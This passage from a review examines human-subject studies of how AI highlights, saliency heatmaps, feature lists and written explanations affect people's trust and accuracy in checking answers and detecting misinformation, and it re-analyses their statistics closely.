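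Some of the wrong answers students accepted had accurate highlights. One problem asked how long a fog bank would take to cover a city. The model highlighted the relevant figures and correctly set up the calculation as 17 times 241, but gave the product as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights showed that the figures came from the question, but not whether the multiplication was right.

A scoring rule makes the size of the effect uncertain. If a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded that the student had judged the answer "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout would lower their score on right answers and raise it on wrong ones, which is the same pattern as in the table.

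The study was also small. If the reported spreads of 20 to 30 percentage points are standard deviations across students, and the two groups were about equal in size, the loss on wrong answers is roughly 2.6 standard errors. The gain on right answers is about 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be chance, so the harm is better established than the benefit.

Taking the averages at face value, highlights add 5.66 points when the model is right and cost 17.38 when it is wrong. By the break-even formula, they stop helping when the model's accuracy falls below

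17.38 / (5.66 + 17.38) ≈ 75.4%

Nguyen and colleagues use the same averages to estimate how well people would check answers on 17 sets of test questions. They predict an average improvement of 3.3 points, because the models were usually right at least 80% of the time. Part of that improvement comes from the prompting method, which made the models more accurate. On a set of spatial puzzles that the models got right only 59% to 72% of the time, the researchers predict that people would do worse with highlights, whichever of the five models wrote the answers.

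Even above the break-even point, highlights can raise overall accuracy while causing people to miss more errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. At the rates in the table, students with highlights would reject 140 right answers instead of 191, but accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. They would make fewer mistakes in total, but the highlights would do more harm than good if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

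### When unmarked text looks checked

Students also accepted a wrong answer about how many field goals a kicker had scored in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two of them and answered "two".

Readers may even assume that software has checked the unmarked text and found nothing wrong. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *SPANUQ*, which describes a system that estimates how uncertain a language model is about each claim in its answer. Readers could reasonably make this assumption if an interface highlighted the doubtful claims.

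Highlights based on SpanUQ's scores would often be wrong, because SpanUQ learns from labels that measure consistency. To create the labels, the model answers the same question 20 more times, and a claim gets a high uncertainty score if many of the new answers contradict it. A false claim that the model repeats every time therefore gets a low score. To test the labels, five annotators checked 2,000 claims against outside sources. Of the claims with scores below 0.5, 8.6% were false.

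Because most claims had low scores, even that small share implies about 147 false claims below 0.5, compared with 226 above it. An interface that highlighted only claims above 0.5 would leave about 39% of the false ones unmarked. These could well include popular myths that a model absorbed from its training text, since the model might repeat them consistently.

Zhang and colleagues did not test how readers react. The nearest evidence comes from warning labels on headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people 24 political headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried a warning that Facebook had been using, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The warning made people rate those headlines as slightly less accurate, and the headlines without a warning as slightly more accurate, whether true or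 false. The second effect, called the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the first.

In a second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each headline. This experiment used a more conspicuous label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. When no headlines were stamped, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, that figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones.

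People can reasonably believe an unstamped headline more. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones were stamped, which left 16 true and 4 false headlines unstamped. An unstamped headline was therefore 80% likely to be true, compared with 50% for a headline in the group without stamps. The same inference also made the four unstamped false headlines more believable.

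Whether warnings reduce the spread of false headlines overall depends on how many they cover. In the second experiment, a stamp cut willingness to share by 13.7 points, and the lack of one raised it by 6.4. If those effects stayed the same, warnings would increase the sharing of false headlines whenever they covered fewer than about 32% of them. They might not, because people who know that fact-checkers examine few headlines have less reason to trust an unmarked one. For a highlighter, the corresponding figure is recall, the share of false passages it marks.

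Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to stamp "TRUE" on true headlines that had passed a check. People were then no more willing to share unstamped headlines than they would have been without any stamps. The share of participants who thought that unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. A highlighter could similarly use a second colour for sentences that someone has confirmed. A low SpanUQ score would not justify using that colour, because it indicates only consistency, not that anyone has confirmed the sentence.

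These experiments labeled whole headlines, so they don't establish that readers treat unmarked sentences inside an article the same way. Neither Ramírez and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues measured this. A direct test would put the same unmarked false sentence in two copies of an article, one with highlights elsewhere and one with none, and ask readers whether the sentence is true. The prescribing study gives some reason to expect an effect, because students missed more dangerous prescriptions when the software raised no alert about them than when the students worked without it.

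### Long words look more important

Readers can also misread the marked words. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with a shade of red behind each word. The workers believed the shades showed how much each word had mattered to a model that judged whether a review was positive or negative. They rated the importance of one word in each sentence to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

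The shade already gave the answer, so nothing else about the word should have affected the rating. The researchers assigned the shades at random, so long words were no more likely to be dark than short ones. They then fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to estimate the separate effects of shade, word length and other features, accounting for some people's tendency to give higher ratings than others.

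Shade had by far the largest influence on the ratings, but other factors also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect they rose because longer words have a larger coloured area behind them. Words with strong emotional meaning also got higher ratings, apparently because people confused how much a word affected the model with how much it would have mattered to them. One participant gave a full stop highlighted in red only a 3, unsure why punctuation would be important. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually over the session.

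In a news story, these biases could lead readers to underrate the most important words. If a heatmap gave "not" and "harmful" the same shade in the sentence "this vaccine is not harmful", readers would tend to think "harmful" had counted for more.

The effect of word length has held up in other settings. Schuff and colleagues found it again with 25 German speakers, who believed the model was checking facts. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, a 2023 follow-up, reports it for Wikipedia sentences, in experiments that used both random shades and real SHAP scores. All these experiments measured how people rated a word's importance, so they don't show whether the bias is large enough to change anyone's mind about a story.

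Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections with 60 new participants, this time using integrated gradients from a real model. The first darkened the colours of words that the earlier results predicted people would underrate and lightened those of words they would overrate. This stopped ratings from drifting over the session, but it replaced the original word-length bias with a different one that was just as strong. The second replaced the colours with a separate bar chart on a fixed scale, with one bar per word, so that long words took up no more space than short ones. This removed the effect of word length, but most of the other biases remained, and people still judged a word partly by how its score ranked against the others in the sentence.

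## Word heatmaps and feature lists on news stories

Biases in how people read shaded words matter for misinformation only if the shading changes what people think of a story. Researchers have tested both word heatmaps and feature lists on actual news stories. Feature lists name general properties of a text, such as emotional tone, that influenced the model's classification.

### An assistant that was never wrong

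In *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (Horne, Nevo and colleagues, 2019), 654 crowd workers rated political news articles for reliability, from 1 ("completely unreliable") to 10 ("completely reliable"), and for bias on a similar scale. One group saw only the headline and text. A second group also saw a verdict in bold red type, which began "Our smart AI system says" and gave the probability that the article was reliable or biased. The third group saw the verdict, the four language features that mattered most to the model, and four to eight highlighted examples of those features in the article.

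The verdicts came from two random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Four of the researchers and an outside communications expert checked each article against a checklist to determine the correct verdict. The experiment used only articles on which all five agreed.

| Articles | Scale | Text only | Verdict | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliability | 6.64 | 7.34 | 7.10 |
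| Unreliable | Reliability | 5.01 | 4.79 | 3.84 |
| Biased | Bias | 6.58 | 6.97 | 7.15 |
| Unbiased | Bias | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

The verdict alone made people rate reliable articles significantly higher, but it had no significant effect on the other three kinds. The explanation had its clearest effect on unreliable articles, lowering their average rating by almost a point compared with the verdict alone. It also led people to rate biased articles as more biased than readers of the plain text did. Ratings of unbiased articles did not change significantly, perhaps because a balanced article has nothing, such as an emotional phrase, for software to highlight.

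These readers became better at telling reliable articles from unreliable ones, not just more suspicious. The gap between their average ratings of the two was 1.63 points with the text alone, 2.55 with the verdict and 3.26 with the explanation.

However, the assistant was never wrong about these articles, so anyone who copied its verdicts would have got every one right. On average it gave the reliable articles an 86% chance of being reliable and the unreliable ones a 17% chance, and it was never close to undecided. The experiment therefore measured how much people gain when the assistant is right, but couldn't measure the harm from its mistakes. The explanation made correct verdicts more persuasive, and it might do the same for wrong ones, as the heatmap did on hotel reviews.

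Some participants openly deferred to the assistant. One explained a rating by saying, "I based it on the AI system since I know nothing about this." Calling the system "smart" in the message probably encouraged this.

Participants may also have learned from the explanation what the researchers meant by "reliable" and "biased", which Horne and colleagues did not define for them. The researchers' checklist for the right answers included an overly emotional tone and subjective statements, and the model's features included emotional tone and subjectivity. A participant who saw "text subjectivity" in the feature list could therefore work out one of the criteria. Part of the improvement may come from participants adopting the raters' definition rather than getting better at spotting falsehoods.

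The list also may not have explained each verdict. The researchers ranked features by "mean decrease in impurity", which measures how much a feature helps the trees separate the categories. The standard form of this measure produces one ranking for the whole model, based on the training data, so a feature could rank high and still have had little effect on the verdict for a particular article.

### Which readers gained

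Horne and colleagues also asked participants about their news habits. People who often shared news on social media were the worst at recognising unreliable articles. Without help, they rated these articles 6.25 on average, while people who never shared news rated them 4.5. With the explanation, the averages were 4.25 and 3.75, so frequent sharers improved by 2 points and people who never shared improved by 0.75. People who trusted news from their social contacts also rated unreliable articles too highly, at 5.25 without help and 4.0 with the explanation.

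On reliable articles, people who knew more about politics seemed to benefit more from the verdict. Those very familiar with politics averaged 6.6 without help and 7.7 with the verdict, while those not at all familiar averaged 6.3 and 6.6. People who never read the news did worse with the verdict, averaging 5.6 compared with 6.4 without help.

These differences are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers ran 24 tests of whether the assistance affected some kinds of reader more than others. Only two were significant, both involving trust in mainstream media, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. The results better support the simpler claim that some readers judge news worse than others, with or without help.

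Liberals and conservatives gave similar bias ratings to slanted articles from their own side and from the other side. The researchers had not picked articles on especially divisive issues, though, and political loyalty might matter more on those.

### Sharing news with an assistant that makes mistakes

Mohseni and colleagues used an assistant that was sometimes wrong and a task more like using social media. Participants went through a queue of headlines, half of them true, and decided whether to share each story, report it as fake or skip it. They continued until they had shared 12 stories. They could open related articles for each headline, and in most versions they could also click to see the assistant's verdict and its confidence. They got no feedback on whether their choices were right.

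The researchers recruited 220 crowd workers and analysed data from 201, after removing people who rushed or barely used the interface. Each person used one of five versions. The first had no assistant, and the second showed only the assistant's verdict and confidence. The third added a heatmap of the words in the headline and articles. The fourth replaced the heatmap with charts of how much each article and its source counted toward the verdict, plus the three most important sentences in each article. The fifth combined all of these explanations.

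Of the stories that people shared without an assistant, 68.4% were true, compared with 75.05% when people saw all the explanations. That is about 9.0 true stories instead of 8.2 for every 12 shared, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050). People who saw all the explanations were also significantly better than unaided people at reporting fakes, and 73.8% of the stories they reported were fake.

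The explanations brought no significant gain over the verdict alone. With only about 37 people per group, the comparison could easily have missed a gain of five points. But the best group's score of 75.05% was no better than a person could have achieved by sharing only the stories the assistant labeled true. Half of the stories were true, and the assistant mislabeled true stories as often as false ones, so 75% of the stories it labeled true were true.

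People who saw all the explanations disagreed with the assistant fairly often. They also had their own knowledge and could skip unfamiliar topics. Even so, people using the assistant's verdict and explanations did not outperform the verdict alone.

### Did the heatmap prevent overtrust?

The most striking result came from the group that saw the heatmap without the other explanations. Near the end of the task, participants guessed the assistant's verdict on four stories before seeing it, and then estimated how accurate the assistant had been.

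| Shown with the verdict | Agreement rate | Correct guesses of the verdict | Estimated accuracy of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.70 | in between | 53.05% |
| Word heatmap | 0.51 | 54.65% | 45.55% |
| Article and source charts | about 0.70 | in between | 58.70% |
| All explanations | about 0.70 | 62.20% | 50.38% |

The heatmap group had a significantly lower agreement rate than every other group. Its guesses were significantly worse than those of the group that saw all the explanations, but not significantly worse than those of people who saw only the verdict.

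Mohseni and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a success. They believe participants saw from the heatmap that the assistant was relying on keywords, found this unconvincing and sensibly trusted it less. Participants' comments support part of this account. When asked how the assistant reasoned, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of people who saw only the verdict.

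But participants, on average, underestimated the assistant's accuracy. It was right 75% of the time, and every group's average estimate was below 60%. People who saw no explanation underestimated it by 22 points, and those who saw the heatmap underestimated it by 29, the largest gap of any group. Some individuals may still have trusted it too much.

The agreement rate is also too low to reflect good judgement. Suppose people share or report 100 stories and the assistant is right about 75 of them. Ideal users would agree with the 75 correct verdicts and reject the 25 wrong ones. The heatmap group agreed with only 51 of the 100 verdicts, so it disagreed with at least 24 of the 75 correct ones, or about a third.

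A low agreement rate does not always mean that participants rejected the verdict, because some may not have opened it. The researchers counted agreement only when a participant had clicked to see the verdict, but divided by all the stories the participant shared or reported. Someone who reached the same answer without opening the verdict would therefore lower the rate. People with all the explanations opened the verdict for 95% of these stories, and the heatmap group opened it significantly less often.

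This could account for much of the drop. Consider a reader who ignores the assistant and is right 68.4% of the time, taking the share of true stories among those shared without help as a rough measure of accuracy. If the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, they will give the same answer on

0.684 × 0.75 + 0.316 × 0.25 ≈ 0.59

or 59% of stories. That is already more than 0.51. If the heatmap group opened 86% of the verdicts and paid no attention to them, the measured rate would be about 0.51. It would also be 0.51 if they opened 73% and agreed with 70% of those. People may have lost interest in the assistant without disagreeing with it more often. Either way, the result looks more like underreliance than a defence against overreliance.

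The heatmap prevented overreliance only if people's agreement with the assistant fell mainly when its verdicts were wrong, but the researchers report a single agreement rate for right and wrong verdicts together. They also compared accuracy only among people with no assistant, with the verdict alone and with all the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people with only the heatmap shared more true news or less.

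The group given all the explanations also saw the same kind of heatmap, and 52.8% of them mentioned keywords, yet their agreement rate stayed near 0.70. Knowing that the assistant used keywords was evidently not enough to make people agree with it less. Perhaps the article and source charts reassured them that it also used other information. The assistant combined four classifiers, some of which did use articles and sources. If the verdicts in the heatmap version came from the same combination, the incomplete explanation misled people who concluded that the assistant used only keywords.

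The guesses also don't suggest that the heatmap helped people understand the assistant well. By the same calculation as before, someone who always assumed the assistant would share their own opinion would guess correctly about 59% of the time. The heatmap group did worse, and the group with all the explanations did only slightly better. One participant recalled matching just one verdict in four and concluded that "maybe I didn't understand anything that well".

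The heatmaps may have been so little help in predicting the verdict because they used attention weights. As in the hotel review experiments, these weights did not show which answer a word favoured.

People who guessed the assistant's verdicts better shared a larger proportion of true news (a correlation of 0.305). Mohseni and colleagues suggest that these people could anticipate the assistant's mistakes and avoid them. But knowing more about the news or paying more attention might help people do better at both tasks, which might also explain the correlation.

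Mohseni and colleagues wrote in their 2020 preprint that people adjusted their trust to the model's limitations. In the abstract of the 2021 published version, which has the same title, they wrote that people adjusted it to "their perceptions of model limitations". This more careful wording fits the evidence better, because participants greatly underestimated the assistant's accuracy.

### Trust over the course of the task

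A companion paper offers some support for the original interpretation. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, asked 160 participants to estimate the assistant's accuracy after each of three sets of stories. Estimates most commonly rose and then fell, as they did for 36.3% of participants. Another 23.6% raised their estimates throughout, and 21.0% lowered them throughout. Most people who saw the heatmap raised their estimates and then lowered them, while steady increases were more common among those who saw the verdict alone or the charts.

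This fits the idea that the heatmap impressed people at first and disappointed them later. The researchers call the pattern overtrust that people corrected, but they define it by the shape of the curve. An estimate that rose from 50% to 60% and then fell to 45% would count as overtrust even if it was always too low.

The companion paper gives the assistant's accuracy as 66.6%, although it describes the same schedule of one mistake after every three right verdicts, which works out at 75%. Even if the lower figure is correct, an agreement rate of 0.51 means that at least 23% of the right verdicts would not have been followed, and the heatmap group's estimate of the assistant's accuracy would be about 21 points too low.

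Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in agreement in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*. They showed 344 people an online discussion about vaccines in which an AI system had flagged two of six comments as disinformation. Some participants saw only the flags. Others could open an explanation that described the suspicious characteristics and pointed to the relevant passages, with or without a confidence score. On a seven-point scale, median agreement with the flags was 6 without an explanation and 5 with either version. Median trust also fell, from 5.17 without an explanation to 4.58 with one and 4.67 with an explanation and confidence score.

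Bezzaoui and colleagues measured agreement rather than accuracy, so their result has the same ambiguity. Because the experiment had only two flagged comments, it could provide little evidence about whether people can tell right flags from wrong ones.

### Three pictures of the same scores

The poor results with attention heatmaps could come from the scores or from the way the interface displayed them. Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, separated the two by showing the same invented scores in different displays. They gave 180 crowd workers 12 political headlines, half of them true, each with a "TRUE" or "FALSE" label from a simulated assistant. Thirty people saw only the label. Five other groups of 30 each also saw one type of mock explanation, in the style of LIME, SHAP, attention weights, social media comments or excerpts from other news articles.

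Any given word had the same importance in the LIME, SHAP and attention mock-ups. The LIME and SHAP versions also showed whether the word counted towards "true" or "false", while the attention version used shades of a single colour.

Participants rated each headline as false, somewhat false, somewhat true or true. Lim and Perrault turned each answer into a score from 1 to 4, with 4 for a confident right answer and 1 for a confident wrong one. They call this score agreement with the fact-checker, but they calculated it from whether the headline was true. Those measures are the same only if the fact-checker labeled every headline correctly, so this experiment, like the one by Horne and colleagues, apparently could not detect overreliance.

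People who saw only the label averaged 3.24, and the attention group averaged 3.21. The SHAP group averaged 3.49, significantly higher than both. None of the other explanations differed significantly from the label alone. SHAP and attention displayed the same scores, so the difference between the two groups must come from presentation or chance.

Lim and Perrault describe the benefits as modest. SHAP's advantage over the label alone was a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Over 12 headlines, this equals moving three answers by one step, for example from "somewhat true" to "true". The average answer already leaned the correct way, so some of the gain may be extra confidence in answers people would have given anyway. The type of explanation accounted for only about 2.7% of the variation in scores.

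That percentage also matches a calculation with 360 scores, so the researchers may have used two scores for each person, one for true headlines and one for false. Treating two scores from the same person as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. With only 30 people per group, SHAP's advantage also needs replication.

Scores also varied less among people who saw LIME or SHAP than among those who saw only the label. The standard deviation was 0.57 with the label alone, 0.44 with SHAP and 0.39 with LIME. Lim and Perrault take this as a sign that people relied on the explanations, and they consider the more uniform judgements a benefit. Uniformity is a benefit when the label is right, but if people agree because they are all following the label, a wrong one would lead them to the same mistake.

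The explanations did not significantly affect whether people would consider sharing the headlines. On a five-point scale, average willingness was 2.28 with the label alone, 2.08 with LIME, 2.04 with SHAP and 2.29 with attention. The effects on true and false headlines did not differ significantly either. Individual answers varied widely, so a study with groups of this size could have missed a difference of nearly half a point. Still, the results give no reason to expect that adding a heatmap to a label would much slow the spread of false stories.

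Two participants also worried that people could learn which words the system penalised and avoid them. Because LIME and SHAP displays show these words directly, Lim and Perrault suggest keeping the displays for engineers and fact-checkers, and giving the public explanations that draw on outside examples or are written in ordinary language.

### Doubts that spread to true stories

Feature lists can also affect stories that the software hasn't flagged. In *Reliability Matters*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in three experiments with 2,692 people in total. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 headlines about COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. All 12 false headlines carried a warning that an AI system disputed them, and none of the true ones did, so this simulated assistant was always right too. Some people also saw a bar chart under each warning that scored the headline's content,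 source and user comments.

In the first experiment, blue bars showed how credible each factor was. They did not significantly change ratings of the false headlines, but they lowered ratings of the true ones, which had no warning or chart. In the second experiment, red bars showing how false each factor was lowered ratings of the false headlines, from 3.17 with the warning alone to 2.89. Ratings of the true headlines also dropped slightly, from 5.48 to 5.33, but not significantly.

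The charts did not significantly change the gap between people's ratings of true and false news in either experiment. The red bars may therefore have helped by making people more suspicious of news in general, not by making them better at telling true stories from false ones.

Seo and colleagues suggest that the charts taught people what to look for, and that people then applied the same criteria to headlines without a warning and suspected the system of missing some fakes. This is nearly the opposite of the implied truth effect, but both may happen at once. A warning can make people think unmarked stories have been checked, while an explanation of the warning reminds them that the checker can make mistakes.

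Assurances about the system eased these doubts. In the third experiment, people who read that the system was fairly reliable rated true headlines at 5.68, while those who read that it would probably make many mistakes rated them at 5.35. In all three experiments, people who saw the warning without a chart trusted the system most.

### From word weights to written explanations

The classifiers behind these experiments are now out of date. Horne and colleagues' random forests relied on language features that researchers had defined in advance. Mohseni and colleagues' four classifiers together classified 73.65% of the test stories correctly, and Lim and Perrault's mock-ups copied designs published between 2018 and 2021. Large language models can now describe what is suspicious about a claim in ordinary sentences. Readers can more safely defer to a more accurate model, but its accuracy doesn't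 show whether its explanations help them notice its remaining mistakes.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, tested free-text explanations written by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. In their first experiment, 213 participants judged eight claims about COVID-19. Those without explanations were right 57.67% of the time. Those who read an explanation of each claim's wording, such as its tone and sentence structure, were right 73.06% of the time, which is about 1.2 more correct answers out of eight.

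This gain is much larger than the one from heatmaps, but the explanations probably worked partly as verdicts. Although the researchers left out the model's overall verdict so that people would think for themselves, each explanation was still an argument that the claim was correct or misleading. The researchers also excluded participants who failed a question about the explanations' conclusions.

Some participants in the experiment saw the explanation of the wording together with one about the speaker and the setting. Their accuracy was 85.06% when the two explanations supported the same conclusion, but 60.56% when they contradicted each other, which was not significantly better than with no explanation. This also suggests that participants were mainly following the explanations' conclusions, because people who had learned to weigh the wording for themselves should have kept some advantage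 when the explanations disagreed.

Judging a claim by its style is still unreliable when the explanation is written in fluent sentences. Gong and colleagues give the example of a statement that the pandemic had "deeply shaken our world", which might be labelled misleading because its language is emotional, but could still be true. GPT-4o could produce a plausible explanation for every verdict it gave, yet only 67.45% of its verdicts were right across the larger pool of claims from which the researchers chose their test items.

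## A news dashboard tested on journalists and crowd workers

Gong and colleagues tested written explanations on lay readers, without highlights for comparison. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) combined highlights and written explanations in one tool and tested it on journalists and crowd workers. They were motivated partly by the European Union's AI Act, which requires meaningful explanations from some AI systems but does not define what makes an explanation meaningful.

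### Eight stories and three versions

The News Verification Dashboard showed a news story with its topic, source and date, along with an AI system's rating of how truthful the story was, from 0% to 100%. The AI system was simulated, so the researchers had prepared every rating and explanation in advance.

The researchers took eight stories about the environment, crime and gender from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, and experts in media and computer science labelled them by hand. The assistant rated six stories correctly, of which one was clearly true, one was clearly false, and four mixed in some false or misleading content. It got the other two wrong, rating a true story as false and a false story as true. The researchers picked clear-cut stories for these two errors so that people would have a fair chance of noticing them.

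Each participant used one of three versions of the dashboard. The basic version showed only the rating. The highlight version also marked claims worth checking in yellow and emotional wording in cyan, and included a readability label. The third version had no highlights but added a free-text explanation of why the story was true or false.

The readability label came from the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade needed to follow a text:

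grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A story with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word gets a grade of about 11.1. The dashboard labelled grades below 10 "easy", grades from 10 to 12.5 "medium" and higher grades "hard". The idea is that reliable outlets use more long sentences and technical terms than unreliable ones, though Schmitt and colleagues note that earlier research on misleading tweets found readability of limited use.

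Participants rated each story's truthfulness before and after seeing the assistant's rating. They also answered a few questions after each story and a longer questionnaire at the end. The researchers recruited 600 people and excluded 167 who failed screening questions, which left 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists from media outlets that work with the research institute. According to the paper's main text, 8 journalists used the plain version, 9 the highlights and 10 the free text.

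### Crowd workers improved and journalists hardly changed

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| Assistant | 75% | |

These figures combine all three versions. Crowd workers improved from about 5.8 correct answers out of 8 to about 6.6, a significant gain. The journalists' gain was roughly two extra correct answers in 216 judgements, which was not significant. Schmitt and colleagues don't explain how they scored percentage ratings as right or wrong, but the assistant's score of 75% fits counting a rating as right if it is on the correct side of 50%.

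Unlike the readers of hotel reviews, the crowd workers ended up more accurate than the assistant. They scored 82%, whereas copying all its ratings would have scored 75%, so they must have rejected at least some of its wrong ratings.

The choice of stories made this easier than usual. The assistant was right about all four murky stories and wrong only about clear-cut ones, so a reader who trusted their own judgement on the clear stories and the assistant's on the murky ones would have got all eight right. A real detector would probably make many of its mistakes on stories that people also find difficult, which would make people and the detector less able to correct each other's mistakes.

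The mix of true and false stories also complicates the result. The researchers' charts have a category for "rather fake" stories but none for "rather true" ones, and the research institute BIFOLD, in *Effective transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025), likewise lists only "rather false", "false" and "true" stories. All four murky stories were therefore probably on the false side, which would make six of the eight false. Calling every story false would then have scored 75%, slightly more than crowd workers scored alone, so greater suspicion could have raised their accuracy without making them better at telling true stories from false ones. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy also rose on the clearly true story.

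### A second look at the same story

Every participant judged each story twice and saw the assistant's rating in between. People may do better the second time simply because they have thought about the story for longer. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists this problem first, explaining that repeating a task can change the results by itself, so a before-and-after comparison needs a control group that repeats the task without the help.

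A second look does help people judge news headlines. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had about 600 people judge whether political headlines were accurate, then judge them again, with no AI involved. People believed fewer of the false headlines the second time, while their belief in the true ones did not fall in the same way. However, participants had to give their first answer within seven seconds while memorising a pattern of dots. Schmitt and colleagues did not impose these constraints, so a second look should have helped their participants less.

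The assistant's ratings must also have influenced people's judgments. After people saw the ratings, their accuracy rose on every type of story that the assistant had rated correctly and fell on the stories it had rated wrongly, a pattern that more time to think would not produce.

The first rating may have reduced this influence. In Bago and colleagues' experiment, people who had given a hurried first answer later judged some headlines less accurately than people who answered only once, apparently because they held on to their first answer. Participants using the dashboard may have been similarly reluctant to change their first rating. Readers of a real news site would usually see the verdict before forming an opinion, so they might follow it more.

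The journalists' accuracy rose on stories the assistant rated correctly and fell on those it rated wrongly, so their average barely changed. The assistant rated six stories correctly and two wrongly, so the overall change is 0.75g − 0.25l, where g is the gain on the correctly rated stories and l is the loss on the others. The journalists improved by one point overall, which means g ≈ 1.3 + l/3. If they lost 12 points on the wrongly rated stories, for example, they gained about 5 on the rest.

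For crowd workers, the nine-point improvement gives g = 12 + l/3. If the loss were 15 points, the gain would be 17 and the break-even accuracy about 47%, so even a mediocre assistant would help. If the loss were 30 points, the gain would be 22 and the break-even accuracy about 58%. The researchers show the actual losses only in a chart. The true break-even point could also be higher, because part of g may come from the second look.

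### Did highlights or explanations add anything?

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free-text explanations raised crowd workers' accuracy almost to the level of journalists. Supporting this would require comparing crowd workers who saw free text with those who saw only the rating, but they report no such test for accuracy. Instead, they compared journalists with crowd workers within each version.

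Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowd workers in the highlight version (p = 0.02), but not in the rating-only version (p = 0.06) or the free-text version (p = 0.32). The researchers take the free-text result as a sign that free text closed the accuracy gap. By the same reasoning, the rating alone would also have closed it, and adding highlights would have reopened it. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against this inference because two differences can be the same size even when only one is significant, so a claim that they differ needs a direct test.

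The published Mann–Whitney results allow an estimate of the gaps between journalists and crowd workers. The test pairs every crowd worker with every journalist and counts the pairs in which the crowd worker scored higher, with ties counting as half. In the highlight version, this count was 410. If the group had 140 crowd workers and 10 journalists, there were 1,400 pairs, so the journalist scored higher in about 71% of them.

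The number of journalists in each group is uncertain. The main text gives 8, 9 and 10, while an appendix table gives 10, 7 and 10. The appendix numbers can't be right, because one count for the highlight version is 973 and those group sizes would allow only 931 pairs. The main-text numbers don't reproduce several of the reported p-values, but groups of 7, 10 and 10 journalists, with 133, 140 and 133 crowd workers, reproduce them well.

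| Shown with the story | p-value for journalists against crowd workers | Pairs in which the journalist scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 0.06 | 71% |
| Rating, highlights and readability | 0.02 | 71% |
| Rating and free text | 0.32 | 59% |

Calculated from these group sizes, the gap was the same with highlights as with the rating alone. Only one of the two gaps was statistically significant, because that group had three more journalists. With free text the gap was 12 points smaller, but the standard error of that difference is about 13 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Using the group sizes in the main text changes the percentages to 74%, 67% and 59%, which are just as uncertain.

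A smaller gap could mean that crowd workers had improved, but it could also mean that the ten journalists who got free text happened to be weaker or that the text misled them. Because everyone rated the stories before seeing any help, the researchers could compare how much crowd workers gained in each version. This would be the most informative test in the experiment, because any benefit from a second look would be the same in all three groups and would cancel out.

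### What the highlights and explanations contained

Schmitt and colleagues placed the highlights by hand, on stories they knew to be true or false. Software would make mistakes, so these highlights may be the best it could achieve. Even so, the results contain no evidence that adding highlights to the rating made anyone more accurate.

Participants also couldn't tell from the story alone what a yellow mark was supposed to mean. Schmitt and colleagues describe these marks in two different ways, as evidence for a story's credibility and as pointers to claims worth checking. Because the yellow and cyan marks always appeared together with a readability label, the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. For example, cyan marks on emotional wording might have made readers warier of a story while a "hard" readability label made it seem more respectable.

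The free-text explanations had a different advantage because they could include facts from outside the story. The researchers based them on material such as the summaries that Snopes publishes above its fact-checks. Schmitt and colleagues call them an idealised version of what future software might write. Readers of the highlight version had only the story, so any difference between the two versions may partly reflect access to a fact-checker's findings. The comparison therefore can't show that sentences are a better format than coloured marks.

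The researchers don't state what kind of explanation accompanied the two mislabelled stories. An explanation based on a real fact-check would contradict the assistant's wrong rating and reveal the error, while one that supported the rating would have to be misleading. The choice would strongly affect how many people noticed the mistakes.

### Trust and perceived usefulness

After each story, participants rated the assistant and its explanations on seven-point scales. Crowd workers found the dashboard significantly more useful, easier to understand and more trustworthy with highlights or free text than with the rating alone. Free text scored slightly higher than highlights (6.3 versus 6.1 for usefulness), but the difference was not significant.

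When journalists saw only the rating, they scored it significantly lower than crowd workers did for usefulness, clarity and trust. With highlights, journalists still trusted the assistant less than crowd workers did, but with free text the two groups' trust did not differ significantly. Highlights and free text both made journalists consider the dashboard more useful. The trust they reported after individual stories did not rise significantly with either, but the trust they reported in the final questionnaire did.

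By the end, the two groups trusted the assistant about equally. Across all versions, crowd workers' trust averaged 6.17 after individual stories and 5.10 in the final questionnaire, while journalists' trust averaged 5.84 and 5.21. The final questionnaire asked different, more detailed questions, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that people lost trust.

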